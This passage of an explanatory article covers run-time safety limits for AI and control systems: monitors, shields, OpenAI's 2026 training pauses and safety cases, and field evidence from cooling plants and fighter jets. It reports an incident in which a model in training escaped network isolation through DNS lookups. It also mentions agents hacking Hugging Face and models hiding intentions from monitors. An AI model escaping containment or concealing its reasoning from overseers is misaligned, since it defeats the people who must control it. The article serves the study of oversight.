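Unlike a shield, Control Room acts only after a monitor has found a problem, so its safety depends mostly on the monitor. The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure and measures only the speed of the switch. It doesn't include the time the monitor takes to detect a harmful action, or measure how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

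OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitored its models. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI then aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent making a call every five seconds could make 720 calls in that hour. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

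By November, the monitor could order a stop itself, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026). This could remove much of the delay if the monitor recognises the problem.

### Why nobody can compute a complete shield

To compute a shield, engineers need to know which states are unsafe and how each action changes the state. For a chatbot, the effect of an action is easy to know, because writing a token just adds it to the text. Identifying the unsafe states is harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no exact rule determines which of them are harmful. A cost model can estimate this, but then the shield has the cost model's errors.

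Nobody knows the effects of every action an agent might take, either. It might run a program it has just downloaded, or send an email whose recipient does something unexpected. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict what every program will do, even given a complete copy of the program. Engineers can first run a command in a copy of the system, but this won't show how a person will react to an email.

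The company can still build shields for small, well-defined parts of the system. For the refund limit, the shield only needs to track how much of the £500 is left. If the agent has refunded £470, the shield blocks any refund above £30. This keeps the total within £500 whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as every refund goes through the shield.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how this kind of limit can fail when it leaves a route uncovered. OpenAI had cut off a model in training from the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's account, the model exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used DNS lookups to contact an outside chatbot. A lookup can carry a short message in the name being looked up, so blocking ordinary web traffic isn't enough. In the terms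 used earlier for planners, the isolation depended on an unsound model of the network, which left out something the real network could do.

### Written prohibitions and outside limits

Developers also write down what their models must not do. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes hard constraints, which are meant to hold whatever the model's other aims, and OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules for its models. These rules affect behaviour through training or through the model reading them, and can't themselves block an action. So although they look like constraints on individual actions, in practice they work more like a cost limit in training than like a shield.

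Written prohibitions can cover much more than a filter that blocks a list of forbidden tool calls. The delivery company could tell its agent never to help anyone stalk a customer, and a capable model could apply this rule to requests that no engineer had thought of. But the model might not recognise a stalker who claims to be a worried relative, or it might have learned the rule imperfectly.

An outside limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the agent has no password for the customer database, no prompt can persuade it to use one to open the database. But the September incident shows that a limit enforced by software can fail if the software is flawed.

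Combining a written rule with a separate filter makes sense if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model breaks the rule on one dangerous request in 1,000, and the filter misses one harmful action in 100. If the failures are independent, harm gets through once in 100,000 dangerous requests. If the filter is a similar language model and the same misleading story causes both to fail, harm could get through as often as once in 1,000.

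### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to having safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, even if it has no plans to release the model.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In its August post, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

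The security upgrades that followed the July attack proved insufficient, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. After the DNS incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. OpenAI credits its monitor with detecting the DNS incident.

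Unlike early stopping, a two-week pause only delays the same training. If the reward and the environment stay the same, the final policy will be under just as much optimisation pressure, so the benefit depends on what the developer fixes during the pause.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and questions how AI developers have adopted it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power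 will be difficult.

A safety case for a training run might include the claim that the model can't reach the internet. The argument could be that a message would have to pass three separate barriers, and the evidence could be a record of attempts to break each one. OpenAI recommends having partly trained versions of its models attack the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which those models train. If one of these versions gets a message out through DNS, the claim is false and the run shouldn't continue.

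According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines also recommend cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, from automated graders, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide its intentions from monitors. It recommends keeping agents' records in storage that nobody can later alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model.

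IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. The real chance would be lower, because colleagues who read the same document are likely to miss the same things. The safety of a run would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for it. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically, much as the charger drops to 10 kW when it receives no message.

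According to Raj, by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job with an agent. OpenAI approves these cases itself, so an approval isn't independent evidence that a job is safe.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, with several layers of isolation and no live internet access. During internal use, employees can give the model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on the model's training, system-level protections and live monitoring at this stage because containment is weaker. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse by the public.

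### A limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. Such limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it.

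To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly between four tokens each time. Lower is better.

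A limit on perplexity doesn't limit optimisation pressure, because developers could train a model for a long time against a flawed reward without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

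OpenAI says its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

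## What has been shown in physical deployments?

Run-time blocks have worked on real cooling plants and aircraft, usually with a person ready to take over. But there have been few trials, most were short, and nearly all the reports come from organisations that built or used the systems.

### Cooling plants

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment, which staff then applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how much energy different settings would use, and the system picks the lowest-energy option that meets limits set by the operators. A separate controller on site checks the choice against its own limits. If the system breaks a limit,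 it switches automatically to a neutral state, and the operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

Gamble and Gao report that when automatic control began, the plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had in the past, and after nine months it used about 30% less. Because they compare the system with historical performance, these savings would include the effect of any other improvement to the plant. They don't say how often the checks rejected a setting or an operator stepped in, so it is unclear which of the protections mattered.

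*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller in much more detail. The controller ran the chillers, the machines that cool a building's water, at a university and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The reward depended only on energy use. Separately, the controller had to keep within 59 limits on its settings and 24 limits on later sensor readings, such as water temperature.

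The controller generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that meet all 59 limits. Ten neural networks predict what each combination would do to energy use and the sensor readings. The controller discards a combination if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). If a combination has an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the two add up to 44.7°F, so the controller keeps it. If the average is 44.4°F and the standard deviation is 0.8°F, the total is 45.2°F, so the controller discards it.

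The learned controller and the building's usual rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand and found savings of 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial building.

The controller could guarantee the 59 limits on settings because it checked them before acting. Meeting the sensor limits depended on predictions, and in the trial Luo and colleagues show results for, the controller met them about as often as the usual rules did. Some sensor limits were too tight for either controller to meet, so the team revised them. The violation rate therefore depends partly on how well people chose the limits.

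The learned controller could act only after the building's operator had switched it on. If it broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable settings, control returned automatically to the usual rules. The researchers and Trane, which supplied the building controls, could also turn it off. The run-time filter was therefore the routine safeguard, with the automatic handover and the people as backups. Training imposed no cost budget.

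One strategy the controller learned shows how much a limit depends on its sensor. The 45°F limit applied to the main water supply's sensor, which read 2°F lower than the chiller's. The controller set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. This was a harmless saving if the chiller's sensor was wrong, but if the supply sensor was wrong, the water was 2°F too warm and no violation was recorded.

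Little evidence from real plants has been published since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work of Luo and colleagues as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a learned controller in a working data centre.

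For liquid cooling, *LC-Opt* (2025) plans to test learned controllers on a small physical plant and then in "shadow mode", where the controller calculates settings but nobody applies them. Shadow mode is safe, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to those settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

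### The Simplex architecture

Both cooling systems can fall back on simpler rules. Control engineers call the general design for this the Simplex architecture. An early paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan, cited in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), presented it as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system runs.

A Simplex system has a complex primary controller, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. Let h(x) be the room to spare in state x before even the backup could no longer prevent harm, and let ε be a safety margin. The switching rule is:

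- if h(x) > ε, use the primary controller
- if h(x) ≤ ε, use the backup controller

Engineers can work out the safe region in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative, in which the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s. The backup manoeuvre takes one second to roll the wings level, during which the aircraft loses 100 m of height. The aircraft then accelerates upwards at 40 m/s² and loses another 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 m before it stops descending. The manoeuvre therefore needs 225 m in total. With a margin of 50 m, the backup takes over at 275 m. With a margin of 500 m, it takes over at 725 m, which leaves more room for errors in the terrain map but interrupts a lot of normal low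 flying.

The designer also has to decide when the backup should hand control back to the primary controller. If it does so as soon as h(x) exceeds ε, the primary controller may fly straight back to the boundary, and the two may keep alternating. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until a stricter condition holds, such as a steady climb.

As with a shield, engineers can retrain the primary controller without re-verifying the monitor and backup. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, sets out how to use run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft systems. Following the standard can help a developer justify a design, but it isn't evidence of how often the design fails in use.

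### Preventing crashes into the ground

The longest record comes from fighter jets with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The primary controller is a human pilot, who can override the system. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If it predicts a collision, at the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet before its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This run-time intervention saved him when he was unconscious and his instructor could only shout over the radio.

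Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the system's developers, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts one save for the F-22 and the Air Force Safety Center counts three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Counts can differ because investigators have to judge whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In development tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

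False alarms matter because pilots may switch off a system that annoys them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had six earlier warning systems, but pilots ignored or disabled those that warned too early, and the accident rate didn't change.

Published false-alarm rates for Auto GCAS are scarce. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, quotes a test-squadron pilot who recalled three unnecessary pull-ups in 1,000 flight hours. Even if he remembered correctly, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 hours.

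A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most interventions are unnecessary. If 600 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year for five years and the system saves 12 of them, it saves one aircraft per 50,000 flight hours. At three false alarms per 1,000 hours, there would be 150 false alarms for every aircraft saved.

Auto GCAS also can't act if the mission computer that feeds it data has failed, according to a former instructor cited in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). The instructor made the point after Taiwan, which hadn't yet installed Auto GCAS on its F-16s, lost one in January 2026. More aircraft will soon have the system, including Israel's F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), and two types of US Navy jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs,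 EA-18s*.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the programme, describes these on its *ACE* page as the first such tests in the air.

The X-62A monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Engineers had proven the trips in the late 1990s, long before anyone installed a learned controller.

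AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in which the safety pilots never had to take over. Edwards Air Force Base says, more narrowly, that the pilots never had to use their disengage switch during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video claiming that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

The human override was available but apparently unused. None of these accounts gives the number of automatic trips, which can disconnect the controller without anyone touching the switch, so it is unclear whether the learned pilots stayed within the limits on their own or the run-time block provided most of the protection.

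### Measured violations in flight

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from another safety system on the X-62A, a filter based on barrier functions called Guardrails. In the September 2024 tests, a human pilot flew the aircraft in place of a learned controller and deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position.

Near most limits, Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

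command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

where λ = e^(−βh) while h, the room to spare, is zero or more, and β sets how late the backup acts. Suppose h is in seconds and β is 0.5. With ten seconds to spare, the backup's share is only 0.7%. With two seconds to spare, it is 37%, so if the pilot asks for 3g and the backup for 1g, the command is about 2.3g. At the boundary, the backup has full control.

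In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet. For g-force, Guardrails only kept the command between 0.2g and 4g, and the measured force went past those limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. The g-force guarantee held only in their simplified model, where the force can't overshoot the command.

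They nevertheless report that all 14 tests succeeded and that the filter satisfied the limits every time. The small overshoots were probably harmless, since an F-16 can fly at well above 4g. But if flight beyond a limit were actually unsafe, the designer would need to set the cap lower. The run-time filter provided the protection in these tests, since the pilot was trying to defeat it.

### How much can a short trial show?

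Zero failures in 1,000 hours of operation is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 3 per 1,000 hours, or 26 a year for equipment that runs all year. This assumes that failures occur independently at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000r), which equals 5% when r = (ln 20)/1000, or about 0.003.

In each cooling trial, the learned controller ran the plant every other day for three months, for a total of roughly 1,000 hours. Even with no serious failures, a trial of that length couldn't have ruled out a failure rate that most building managers would find unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to trials measured in flights or tests.

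| Reported record | Highest failure rate compatible with it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 successful Guardrails tests | 19% of tests |
| 21 X-62A flights with no pilot takeover | 13% of flights |
| 1,670 successful Auto GCAS pull-ups | 0.18% of pull-ups |

Auto GCAS has the strongest result because testers triggered it on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 recoveries in 141 hours of test flights. If a learned controller needs rescuing once every ten hours and at most 0.18% of rescues fail, the accident rate is at most 0.18 per 1,000 hours. Showing this by ordinary flying would take nearly 17,000 accident-free hours. The estimate holds only if the staged emergencies resemble real ones, including those with a broken sensor or a wrong map.

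Even deliberate testing falls far short of the strictest targets. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens once in a billion flight hours. Showing that rate from flight records alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 25,000 years for a fleet of 600 aircraft that each flew 200 hours a year.

These calculations also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day and made fixes to its software during the trials, and neither trial covered a full year of weather. DARPA's team sometimes changed the X-62A's flight software within a day, so hours flown with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

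The sites may not be typical either. Engineers prepared both buildings in the cooling trials for AI control, and Luo and colleagues worked closely with Trane to correct bad data and conflicting limits. A building without that support could have more violations. Developers also choose what to publish, and most of these reports give energy savings or lives saved without a full count of blocked actions, handovers and false alarms. Outside researchers would need those counts, and the hours run on each software version, to estimate how much protection each limit provided.
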